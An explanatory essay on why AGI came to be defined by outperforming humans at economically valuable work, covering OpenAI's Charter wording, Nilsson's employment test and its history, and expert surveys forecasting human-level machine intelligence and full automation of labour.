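# Why AGI came to be defined by outperforming humans at economically valuable work

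## What does it mean to define AGI by economically valuable work?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities would be about as broad as a person's. Narrow systems, by contrast, each do one thing, such as filtering spam or spotting credit card fraud. Researchers have never agreed on how broad or how good a system must be to count as AGI. The best-known definition comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its 2018 Charter, a short statement of mission and principles, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

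A work-based definition identifies AGI by the ability to do the work that people do for pay. A system qualifies by its results, whether or not it thinks or understands as a person does. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) count this focus on results among the definition's strengths and add that economic value offers a possible yardstick.

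The wording of this definition has mattered a good deal. OpenAI uses it to describe its goal, and *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models built at OpenAI, consists of "economically valuable tasks". For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology also depended on whether AGI had arrived. That arrangement ended in April 2026, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

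### "Highly autonomous"

Autonomy is the degree to which a system can pursue a task without human direction or checking. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI systems that act on a user's behalf, collects several ways of grading it. One grades systems by the range of tasks they perform, and its top grade is a system that does everything without oversight or control. OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" suggests something short of that, but OpenAI does not specify how far short.

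Another scale ranks AI agents' autonomy by what remains for the user to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and asks the system for help. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over at any time, while a consultant gives feedback on work that the system leads. An approver only consents or refuses, and an observer watches.

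Feng and colleagues use this scale to separate autonomy from capability, which is what a system is able to do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended if its task is simple. The system's designers therefore choose how much autonomy to grant it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) turns the same idea into a procedure for organisations, which rate an agent's technical abilities on one scale and then decide separately how much autonomy to allow it. "Highly autonomous" could refer to what a system is able to do alone or to what it is allowed to do alone. A system that could run a payroll department alone, but must ask before every payment, is highly autonomous only in the first sense.

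The phrase also bears on who does the work. In labour substitution, or automation, a machine does work in place of a person, while in augmentation it makes a person better at work they still do and direct. The same AI model can be used for both. An accountant who asks it to check her figures for errors is still doing the accounts, but if her firm sends it the ledgers and files whatever comes back, the firm has replaced her. OpenAI's definition fits the firm's use, since it would exclude a tool that made accountants ten times as productive but could not work without them.

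If a person only approves an AI's work, the labour saved depends largely on how much effort checking takes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a gap between what agents can carry out alone and what people have the resources to verify. The first AI products to spread widely produced things users could check in seconds, such as chat replies and short pieces of code. When checking takes nearly as long as the work itself, a careful approver saves little labour, and a hurried one approves work without properly checking it.

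### "Outperform humans"

Outperforming humans means doing better than they do, so a system exactly as good as a person would not meet OpenAI's definition. Other companies set a lower bar. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares OpenAI's wording with Google's, which requires only that an AGI be "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The difference matters when graders compare two pieces of work and often cannot choose between them. GDPval's headline result counts ties as well as wins, so it measures how often a model does at least as well as the professional.

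It is also unclear in what respect the system has to be better. A machine translation might be slightly worse than a professional's but arrive at once and cost a thousandth as much. The Charter's definition doesn't mention price, but surveys of AI researchers have included it explicitly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a milestone that requires unaided machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

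The definition also leaves open which humans AI must outperform. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that nobody can score "better than a human" without first specifying which human and at what. The comparison could be with a typical worker in a job or with a leading expert. Morris and colleagues grade AI systems against adults who already have the relevant skill, with their "Competent" level beginning at the 50th percentile of such people and their "Expert" level at the 90th. They match OpenAI's definition to "Exceptional", a still higher level, which is a demanding reading because the definition refers only to "humans". Patwardhan and colleagues compared AI models with professionals who had 14 years of experience on average, so their bar was also well above a new recruit. The bar also depends on what tools the humans may use. An accountant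 with an AI assistant is harder to beat than one without, so the bar rises as more workers get such help.

A system could outperform the relevant people in the relevant respects and still not be used. Feasibility concerns whether machines could do a job, and adoption concerns whether employers use them for it. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts that used a similar definition of AGI, one participant pointed out that "matches or outperforms" could describe a system capable of the work or a system already doing it in the economy. The HLMI survey ruled out the second reading by instructing participants to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Morris and colleagues also favor feasibility, since law and social custom can keep a capable system out of a job. But they see why a reader might think the Charter requires adoption, because "economic value" suggests that a system must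 be in use to produce it.

The two readings call for different evidence. A laboratory can test feasibility, at least roughly, before any employer has bought the system, whereas adoption shows up in company accounts and employment figures, possibly much later. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* attributes the delay to the many other innovations an industry needs before a new capability becomes productive. The pace of those innovations depends on people and institutions. But Aguilera Briones notes that without deployment, it is hard to be sure a machine could do the job.

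### "Most"

"Most" presumably means more than half, but people interpret such words differently. The digital minds survey used the phrase "almost all" in its definition of AGI, and one expert found this too vague to answer and settled on 99% of US jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, lists ambiguities in OpenAI's definition, including what "most" means and which tasks qualify.

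The larger difficulty is whether to count tasks or jobs. A task is a piece of work, such as drafting a letter or reconciling two sets of figures, and a job is a bundle of tasks that an employer gives to one person. Economists who study automation usually start from tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), for instance, assumes that all human work divides into small, unchanging tasks of differing complexity. It also assumes that people can do all of these tasks, while machines can do only the ones that have been automated.

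The share of tasks a system can do may differ greatly from the share of jobs it can do. Suppose every job in an economy consists of ten tasks, and a system outperforms people at nine of the ten in each. It can do 90% of all tasks but no whole job. With the same system, an employer of ten people might give all their remaining tasks to one worker and lay off the other nine, or might keep all ten and produce more. Researchers' own forecasts have also depended on whether the unit is tasks or jobs. The HLMI survey had separate questions about all tasks and all occupations, and the forecasts differed by decades.

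A third method weights work by what it earns. This follows the words "economically valuable" most closely, and it counts an hour of a surgeon's time as much as many hours of a cleaner's.

### "Economically valuable work"

Read narrowly, economically valuable work is paid work, so a childminder's work counts but a parent's care for the same child does not. A wider reading includes unpaid care and housework, whose value could be estimated from what a household would have to pay someone else to do them. OpenAI does not say which reading it means. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, lists economic value as one of several value-laden choices in defining AGI, and describes OpenAI's definition as perhaps the most explicit about its values.

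The definition also leaves open whether physical work counts. Read literally, it includes physical work, since much paid work consists of lifting, cleaning, building and nursing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. That evidence is indirect, but GDPval also supports their reading, since Patwardhan and colleagues chose mostly digital occupations and left manual tasks out of the first version. Software alone could meet a definition limited to computer work, but one that covers all paid work would also require very good robots.

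### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much these choices matter. Imagine an economy of 100 workers in three groups.

| Group | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Share of all pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 55 | $20,000 | $1.1 million | 27% |
| Office workers | 30 | $50,000 | $1.5 million | 37% |
| Specialists | 15 | $100,000 | $1.5 million | 37% |
| Everyone | 100 | | $4.1 million | 100% (after rounding) |

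In this example, an AI system outperforms the office workers and the specialists at everything in their jobs but cannot do care work. Those two groups make up 45 of the 100 workers, so the system falls short of "most" if we count workers. They earn $3 million of the $4.1 million in total pay, or 73%, so it passes comfortably if we count pay.

Now suppose that a person must sign off every piece of specialist work, perhaps because the law requires it. Feng and colleagues call a person in this role an approver. The system is as capable as before, so the figure is still 73% if "highly autonomous" means that the system could work alone. But if the phrase describes how the system actually works, only the office work counts. That work accounts for $1.5 million, or 37% of pay, so the system no longer passes. On this second reading, repealing the law could make the system AGI even though the system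 itself hadn't changed.

The other phrases also change the figure. If the best specialists set the standard and the system beats only typical ones, specialist work no longer counts and the share is again 37%. If the test is adoption, and the system so far does one third of the office work and none of the specialist work, it does $500,000 worth, or 12%. The amount of unpaid work would have to be large, though not absurdly so, to bring the system's share below half. The care and housework that people do at home, priced at a care worker's wage, would do this if it came to more than $1.9 million, which is what 95 care workers earn.

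The measure also depends on timing, because automating work can change its price. Suppose the system does the office and specialist work for a tenth of what people used to charge, while the amount of work and the care workers' pay stay the same. Spending on that work falls from $3 million to $300,000. Total spending is now $1.4 million, of which care accounts for 79% and the machines' work for 21%. The system does most of the economically valuable work at the old wages, but about a fifth at the new prices. Both calculations are correct, but a definition can avoid the problem by fixing a date. Aguilera Briones cites a definition from forecasting that does this by requiring the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025.

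The differences between these readings matter because AI improves unevenly across kinds of work. If it improved evenly, a system that passed on one reading would soon pass on the rest. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes this point about the many definitions of AGI in circulation. AI's abilities have turned out to be "highly jagged", far ahead in some areas and behind in others, so systems may meet different definitions at very different times. Systems may also meet different readings of one definition at very different times, as with the invented system, which is excellent at office work but useless in a care home.

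OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. At the same briefing, he acknowledged that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

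## Where did the idea of judging machine intelligence by paid jobs come from?

AI researchers predicted that machines would do all human work long before anyone used this as a definition of AGI. In the 1960s Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who helped found the field of AI, wrote that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord, a catalogue of predictions about AI, attributes the sentence to his 1965 book *The shape of automation for men and management*, while the blog series *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to his *The New Science of Management Decision*. Both titles concern management, where people naturally ask whose work a new machine can do.

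Simon had earlier judged machines by the problems they could handle. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes a speech he wrote with his colleague Allen Newell, in which he said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "the range of problems they can handle" would before long match the range to which people had applied their minds. That range only partly overlaps with paid work, because people prove theorems that nobody pays for, and some jobs, such as washing dishes, hardly test the intellect.

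Neither statement was a definition. Simon was predicting what machines would do, not proposing "any work a man can do" as a test of machine intelligence. But people could check his prediction, and it failed. AGIRecord notes that by 1985 no machine could do arbitrary human work.

Around that time Nils Nilsson, another early AI researcher, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil. He thought people should welcome this because most would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs, and he gave one economic and one psychological reason why many feared it instead. He was then treating the loss of jobs as a consequence of AI, but twenty-one years later he used the jobs machines could do to measure AI's progress. His earlier enthusiasm may explain why he considered automating jobs a reasonable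 goal, though this is a guess.

### Two origins of the term AGI

Nilsson wrote about "human-level" AI. The term "artificial general intelligence" came from elsewhere, and two sets of people arrived at it separately.

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a 1997 conference on nanotechnology (Gubrud, 1997). He meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious or have any ability that their job did not call for. "What matters is that such systems can be used to replace human brains", he wrote, and his examples included running a mine, piloting an airplane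 and planning a battle.

Gubrud cared about machines replacing people because he was worried about arms races. People had always limited how fast a country could arm itself and fight, because they get tired, go home to rest, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. Machines had not removed that limit because none was "a general replacement for the human brain". With one, he argued, a country's factories and weapons could run themselves and go into action "without delay or resistance". He also expected wage labor to "evaporate" as one of the organizing principles of the world economy.

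Gubrud's definition of AGI was already based on work, twenty-one years before OpenAI's. It required AGI to be able to substitute for people, but not to outperform them. It also covered war, which has no market price. Gubrud was giving a warning, while OpenAI was describing a goal.

The term spread through a different group, whose members did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". However, Peter Voss, another AI researcher, said in an interview with Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together.

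The new name stressed the breadth of a system's abilities. Goertzel liked its link to the "g factor", psychologists' term for the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He had rejected "strong AI", partly because it implied that existing systems were weak and partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. He also had doubts about the word "artificial", because he did not think of AGI as just a matter of building tools. The preface to *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) distinguished AGI research from ordinary AI research by its explicit focus on "engineering general intelligence in the short term". The same year, Goertzel (2007) described an AGI system as one that could reflect on itself and "creatively learn and adapt". Neither description mentioned jobs.

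Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years after choosing the title. So although the earliest known definition of AGI was about replacing people at work, the people who made the term popular got neither the term nor that idea from Gubrud.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson proposed his employment test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, a 2005 article in *AI Magazine*. He wanted it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Others were looking for a replacement too. In the same issue, Cohen (2005) observed in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* that the one thing everyone liked about Turing's test was its use as a proxy. Conversation seems to draw on so many abilities that a machine that could converse could presumably do many other things.

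Nilsson proposed testing the other abilities directly. In the central passage, reprinted in a post by the Foresight Institute, he wrote that to pass, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He would measure progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". Machines that could do 300 jobs on a list of 1,500 would therefore score 20%.

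Nilsson pointed to America's Job Bank, an online employment service, as a source of jobs. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), a lecture at Stanford, he says it listed more than 1,500. He printed a sample of 22, ranging from financial examiner, geographer and paralegal to dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. These jobs require anywhere from almost no training to years of it.

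By a rough count, eight of the 22 jobs are mainly manual work, and five more, such as security guard and tour guide, require someone on site. A system without a body might do the remaining nine, so software that did all of them perfectly would score about 40% on the sample. The list includes much more physical and in-person work than GDPval, whose occupations are mostly digital.

The humbler jobs were worth including because AI may be able to do some expert work before it can do what a child does. If so, a test made up of expert work will overstate how close AI is to human level. Nilsson ended his 2008 lecture with a chart, credited to Peter Hart, that plotted AI's progress by human age. The ages fell over time, from a 40-year-old diagnostician in about 1970 to a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005, and AI had yet to reach the ten-year-old.

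The scoring leaves open how much each job should count. If each job title counts once, geographers matter as much as retail salespeople, although there are far more salespeople. Weighting by workers or by pay would give different scores, as in the invented economy of the previous section. Nilsson also asked only for "acceptable" performance, a lower bar than the Charter's "outperform". A machine that cleaned hotel rooms adequately, but no better than people do, would meet his standard but not OpenAI's.

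Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult and that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He replied by asking what else they thought "human-level AI" could mean, since people already hold all these jobs. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to be working on human-level AI but has something much smaller in mind. But it leaves out the fact that no one person can do every job on the list, so a perfect score would require the abilities of a whole workforce.

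#### Why he tested capability

Nilsson wrote that programs must be able to do the jobs, then considered whether anyone had to actually use them for that work. He decided that researchers could "finesse" this question and test only "whether or not we have the capability to automate" the jobs. Part of his reason, according to MIRI's *What is AGI?*, a 2013 post by Luke Muehlhauser, was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, "just as manufacturing buggy whips did".

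The job of making buggy whips for carriage drivers disappeared when cars replaced carriages, without any machine having to learn the trade. Anyone who measured machine intelligence by counting lost jobs would have wrongly credited machines with that skill. Nilsson avoided this error by considering whether machines could do a job rather than whether they were actually used to do it.

#### Why he wanted systems that could learn

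The employment test assumes that if machines can do the jobs people are paid for, AI has reached human level. This does not follow from Nilsson's claim, which seems right, that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". If engineers wrote a separate program for each of the 1,500 jobs, and each program was useless outside its own job, together they would score 100% on the test, but none of them would have anything like general intelligence.

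Nilsson wanted the test to be passed by "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than by special-purpose systems (quoted in Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*). He advised starting with a system that had "minimal, although extensive" built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning. People would then teach it jobs, more or less as they teach each other.

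Nilsson's 2008 lecture suggests where this idea came from. He began with Alan Turing's point that a single universal computer can do the work of many different machines, because people can program it for a new job instead of building a new machine. Later he listed Turing's "child programme", a simple program that people would educate, among the approaches AI had tried. An educable system extends Turing's point, since people could teach it a new job instead of writing a new program. It would also cope better with a changing economy, because it could learn another job if its old one disappeared, whereas a program built only for that job would become useless.

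Nilsson's preference for educable systems was advice about research, however, and did not affect the score. A thousand narrow programs that could together do the same jobs as one general learner would get the same score. Anyone who adopted Nilsson's measure without his advice could therefore lose the generality that the term AGI was meant to stress.

### How the test travelled

Nilsson said in 2008 that little work was being done toward human-level AI. Researchers were instead applying the field's tools to problems in areas such as medicine, genomics and business. The people who took up his test mostly belonged to the small community that had begun to call its subject AGI.

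The Foresight Institute's post named it the "Nilsson Test" and treated the coffee test as a special case. The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's 2007 prediction that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Nilsson's list of jobs includes hotel maid, which involves chores at least that hard, so a machine that could do every job on the list could presumably make coffee too. A second post, Foresight Institute's *AI*, doubted that any existing robot could come close to passing the coffee test, "much less the full Nilsson Test".

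In the first post, measuring intelligence by jobs also led quickly to the question of what people would live on if an AGI could do most or all human jobs. The post's answer was comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, as long as their relative strengths differ. It proposed building robots with minds unlike ours so that their relative strengths would differ from ours.

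#### A goal for the AGI roadmap

Adams and eleven colleagues, including Goertzel, adopted Nilsson's statement as their goal after a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, held to draw up a roadmap for AGI research. Because human intelligence is so varied, they wrote, a comprehensive and fine-grained way of measuring AGI was "practically impossible". They encouraged research on precise measures of particular abilities, but wrote that for the time being "a pragmatic, high-level goal is the best we can agree upon".

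Researchers with many competing theories could agree on work as a measure of machine intelligence, because one who favors logic and one who favors brain simulation can both accept that a human-level machine should be able to do human jobs. They did not argue that intelligence consists of doing paid work.

Adams and colleagues also kept Nilsson's demand for generality. The first requirement on their list was that a system should not need reprogramming for new tasks. One of their examples was IBM's Watson, which had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. They noted that people would have to reprogram much of its technology to use it for insurance or call-center work, and likened this to performing brain surgery on a person for every new kind of task.

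Although they quoted Nilsson, they based the roadmap on developmental psychology rather than jobs. They laid out human abilities along two lines, one from Jean Piaget's stages of childhood development and the other from Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and their culture. They placed seven scenarios as milestones between infancy and adulthood. In their own words, the goal was human-level performance across "the full breadth of cognitive and intellectual abilities". The documented influence of the employment test on the roadmap is therefore limited.

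#### Four tests in order of difficulty

Muehlhauser gave the test a larger role. He was then running MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and he later moved to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wrote his post to answer the complaint that AGI was too ill-defined to discuss. It offers four operational definitions, meaning definitions by a test that somebody could in principle carry out, in what he took to be increasing order of difficulty:

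1. **The Turing test**, in the version for the $100,000 Loebner Prize. A program must convince half the judges that it is human during a 30-minute conversation that includes sound and images.
2. **The coffee test**, which he credits to Goertzel and colleagues. A robot must go into an average American house, find the coffee and the machine, work out the buttons and make a cup.
3. **The robot college student test**, also from Goertzel. A robot must enroll at a human university, take classes "in the same way as humans" and earn its degree.
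4. **Nilsson's employment test**.

These tests measure different things. The coffee test is hard because the house is unfamiliar; factory machines already do chores well in places designed for them. A robot student has to learn from the same lectures and exercises as everyone else, so its test also covers how it acquires knowledge. The employment test covers far more ground than either but sets no conditions on how a machine acquired its skills. It is also the only one of the four with a natural partial score, since a test like earning a degree can only be passed or failed.

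Muehlhauser's ranking makes most sense for a machine that passes the whole employment test. It fits partial scores less neatly, because software that could do the nine desk jobs in Nilsson's sample would have made substantial progress on Nilsson's measure while still being unable to make a cup of coffee.

To make the employment test usable, Muehlhauser suggested drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each. For truck driving, this could be the written and driving exams for a US commercial license. He admitted that the test was a bit "unfair", because he doubted that any one human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they could spend a lifetime training for each, and an AGI that learned fast and never slept could presumably do the equivalent. Exams would still be an imperfect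 measure of whether a system could do the jobs.

Muehlhauser leaned towards Nilsson's employment test, although his own idea of general intelligence had little to do with employment. He described it as the capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to achieve goals well in many different areas, and associated it with transferring learning between areas. He also imagined a "Kludge AI" that joined many of the best narrow programs into one system. He denied that it would be generally intelligent, because it might not be able to deal with new problems or transfer its learning. Yet a large enough kludge, with a program for every job on the test's list, would pass the employment test.

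The history he tells gives some support to that choice. In 1958 Newell, Simon and a colleague wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Machines had beaten the best players about 15 years before Muehlhauser was writing, yet AGI still seemed decades away. He thought that in the 1960s he might also have taken a self-driving car for a sign of AGI, but Google had built one using what he called "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in the country in advance. Any single achievement may turn out to have a shortcut. Finding a separate shortcut for each of a thousand jobs would be much harder, though the kludge shows that it is possible in principle. Muehlhauser wrote that Nilsson's definition "will do for now" and expected to pick a new working definition within 20 years.

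The test also lost some of its content as it spread. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* reduces it to a machine performing one economically important job. A single narrow program could pass that version, whereas Nilsson's measured the fraction of jobs that machines could do.

#### Influence and resemblance

The line of influence from 2005 to 2013 is well documented and runs through a small group of people who read one another's work. The Foresight Institute, Adams and colleagues, and Muehlhauser all quote Nilsson. Muehlhauser also cites Adams and colleagues, and thanks Goertzel, one of Adams's coauthors, for comments on his post.

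The links to earlier writers are much weaker. Nilsson knew Simon's work and quoted Simon and Newell in his 2008 lecture on whether a computer can be intelligent, but he did not mention Simon's prediction about "any work a man can do". Gubrud spoke at a Foresight conference, but Foresight's post on the Nilsson Test does not cite him.

Nilsson's article also contains the phrase "economically important jobs", which is close to the Charter's "economically valuable work". The likeness is not enough to show that OpenAI borrowed from him, because it was possible to reach a work-based definition independently. Gubrud did so in 1997, eight years before the employment test existed, by thinking about what an army would need to operate without people.

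## Why did forecasters ask about work instead of intelligence?

A forecaster who asks experts when human-level AI will arrive has to describe an event that they all understand in roughly the same way, or an average of their answers means little. Somebody also has to be able to tell later whether the event happened. The question "When will machines be intelligent?" meets neither requirement. Two researchers could give the same date while imagining very different machines, and could still disagree after that date about whether machines were intelligent. Work is easier to ask about because most people know roughly what a truck driver or an accountant does, and employers already judge whether the work is good enough.

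AI researchers have answered questions of this kind since 1972, when Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series in London. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports that most respondents thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts 19 such surveys by 2022, and their definitions varied.

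### From "most professions" to "every task"

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person. Several later surveys built on this definition, from *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). Of the 170 responses, some came from the most cited authors in AI, and over 40% came from people at AGI conferences, who presumably took the idea more seriously than most. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040. About five years before OpenAI's Charter, this definition was already based on work, though a machine only had to match a typical worker.

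In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wanted to capture what people meant by "human-level AI" or "general AI". They started from Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which required machines to do most professions, and made it much stricter. Unaided machines now had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every" is a very high bar, but respondents don't have to decide how much "most" is. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 machine learning researchers in 2016, and 352 replied. Their pooled forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45.

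Grace and colleagues expected easier milestones to produce earlier dates, other things being equal. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tried an easier one, which required machines collectively to do more than 90% of "economically relevant" tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task". The Charter leaves open how much counts as "most" and which humans to compare with, and this definition specifies both. But the pooled forecast of 296 researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching this easier milestone by 2060, compared with 2058 when Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers by the same method.

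The easier wording may still have had an effect. Different people answered the two surveys, and researchers might have become more pessimistic in the three years between them, which could have hidden it. Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 of the 2016 respondents the original, stricter question again. Their forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, which fits growing pessimism, but the change was not statistically significant. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with the rest because of the new definition.

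Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the threshold within one survey. In 2018 they asked people at three AI conferences when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. The median answers from 164 completed surveys were 10, 25 and 50 years. By these medians, going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%. If that is right, a definition that requires "most" work could be met decades before one that requires "every" task.

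One weakness of Nilsson's employment test is that a large enough collection of narrow programs could pass it. In the same survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked separately about collections of narrow systems and about a single, broadly capable system. For 90% of tasks, the median forecast was 25 years for the collection and 32.5 for the single system. For 99%, it was 50 years for both. These respondents evidently thought the main difficulty was doing nearly all paid work, and that doing it with one general system would add less than a decade.

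### Every task against every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked a second, smaller group to forecast the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers considered this question logically similar to the one about HLMI. But the first group forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, while the second forecast a 50% chance of FAOL within 122 years.

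AI Impacts, the research group that runs these surveys, repeated the experiment in 2022 and, on a larger scale, in 2023. The 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents who had recently published at one or more of six leading venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they were 15% of the people contacted, and the group tested its questions by having volunteers take the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant.

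AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the people who answered each one should have had similar views on average. In 2023, the HLMI question had 1,714 respondents and the FAOL question had 774. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, as in serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility instead of adoption. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the averaged curve reached 50%.

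| Survey | HLMI: every task | FAOL: every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecasts for a 10% chance were much closer together. In 2023 they were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

This gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could seemingly do every occupation too. The organisers point out that achieving HLMI seems to imply FAOL, or at least that FAOL is close. They wrote that they did not know what explained the gap, but suggested several possibilities.

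One possible explanation for the later FAOL forecast is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents who considered FAOL might have allowed for wars or other disasters, but they would have had to think such a disruption quite likely for it to add seven decades to the forecast.

The FAOL respondents also answered different questions first. They forecast when machines could do four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. They may have given a later date for all jobs because they had just been thinking about one that is especially hard to automate. If this explains the gap, it isn't clear which group gave the better forecast, since it is usually a good idea to think of hard cases before answering.

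The January 2024 version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also suggests that respondents may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. The jobs they expected to be automated last are some evidence against this. When the organisers sorted these answers using O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, computer and mathematical jobs were the most common with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49. Respondents who saw robotics as the main obstacle would more likely have named plumbers or roofers. But the earlier question about AI researchers may have made respondents think of computing.

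Alternatively, respondents may have ignored the instruction and given dates for adoption. "Full automation of labour" sounds like something that happens to an economy, so the mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's instruction. Language models drafted most of that text, but people checked and revised it.

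The dates are also less reliable than they look. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied probabilities. Both formats should produce the same forecast, but in 2023 the first group put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away. The fixed years were usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so for the second group, any date as late as 2116 comes from extending a curve well past the last point that anyone estimated. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) notes that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement. Zhang and colleagues add that this type of curve assumes the event will happen eventually, although some respondents may think it never will.

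Even so, the gap has appeared in all three surveys and is too large to dismiss. It makes it hard to say when experts expect AGI in OpenAI's sense, because "most economically valuable work" could refer to tasks or to occupations. Anyone who quotes 2047 has chosen tasks, perhaps without noticing. The respondents may also have thought that a job involves more than its tasks, such as deciding what needs doing and taking responsibility for the result. If so, a machine could pass a test of separate tasks long before it could replace the people who do them.

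### Transformative AI

Some forecasters defined the milestone by its consequences. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy explained why it planned to prioritize the risks of advanced AI. A funder wants to know how many people something would affect, and how deeply, and for that purpose it doesn't much matter whether a machine has a human-like mind. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) therefore defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

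Karnofsky preferred the concept of transformative AI to AGI or HLMI for two reasons. First, a system could change the world while lacking many human abilities, for example by greatly speeding up one important science, and its risks would deserve attention even if they differed from those of a more general system. Second, there are more routes to transformative AI than to a machine that can do everything people do, so it is more likely to arrive soon. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%.

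He recognised that this definition left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed one to help people decide whether transformative AI had arrived. An AI system would qualify in any of three ways:

- It could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a transition of this size.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its total wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
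- It could itself drive such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

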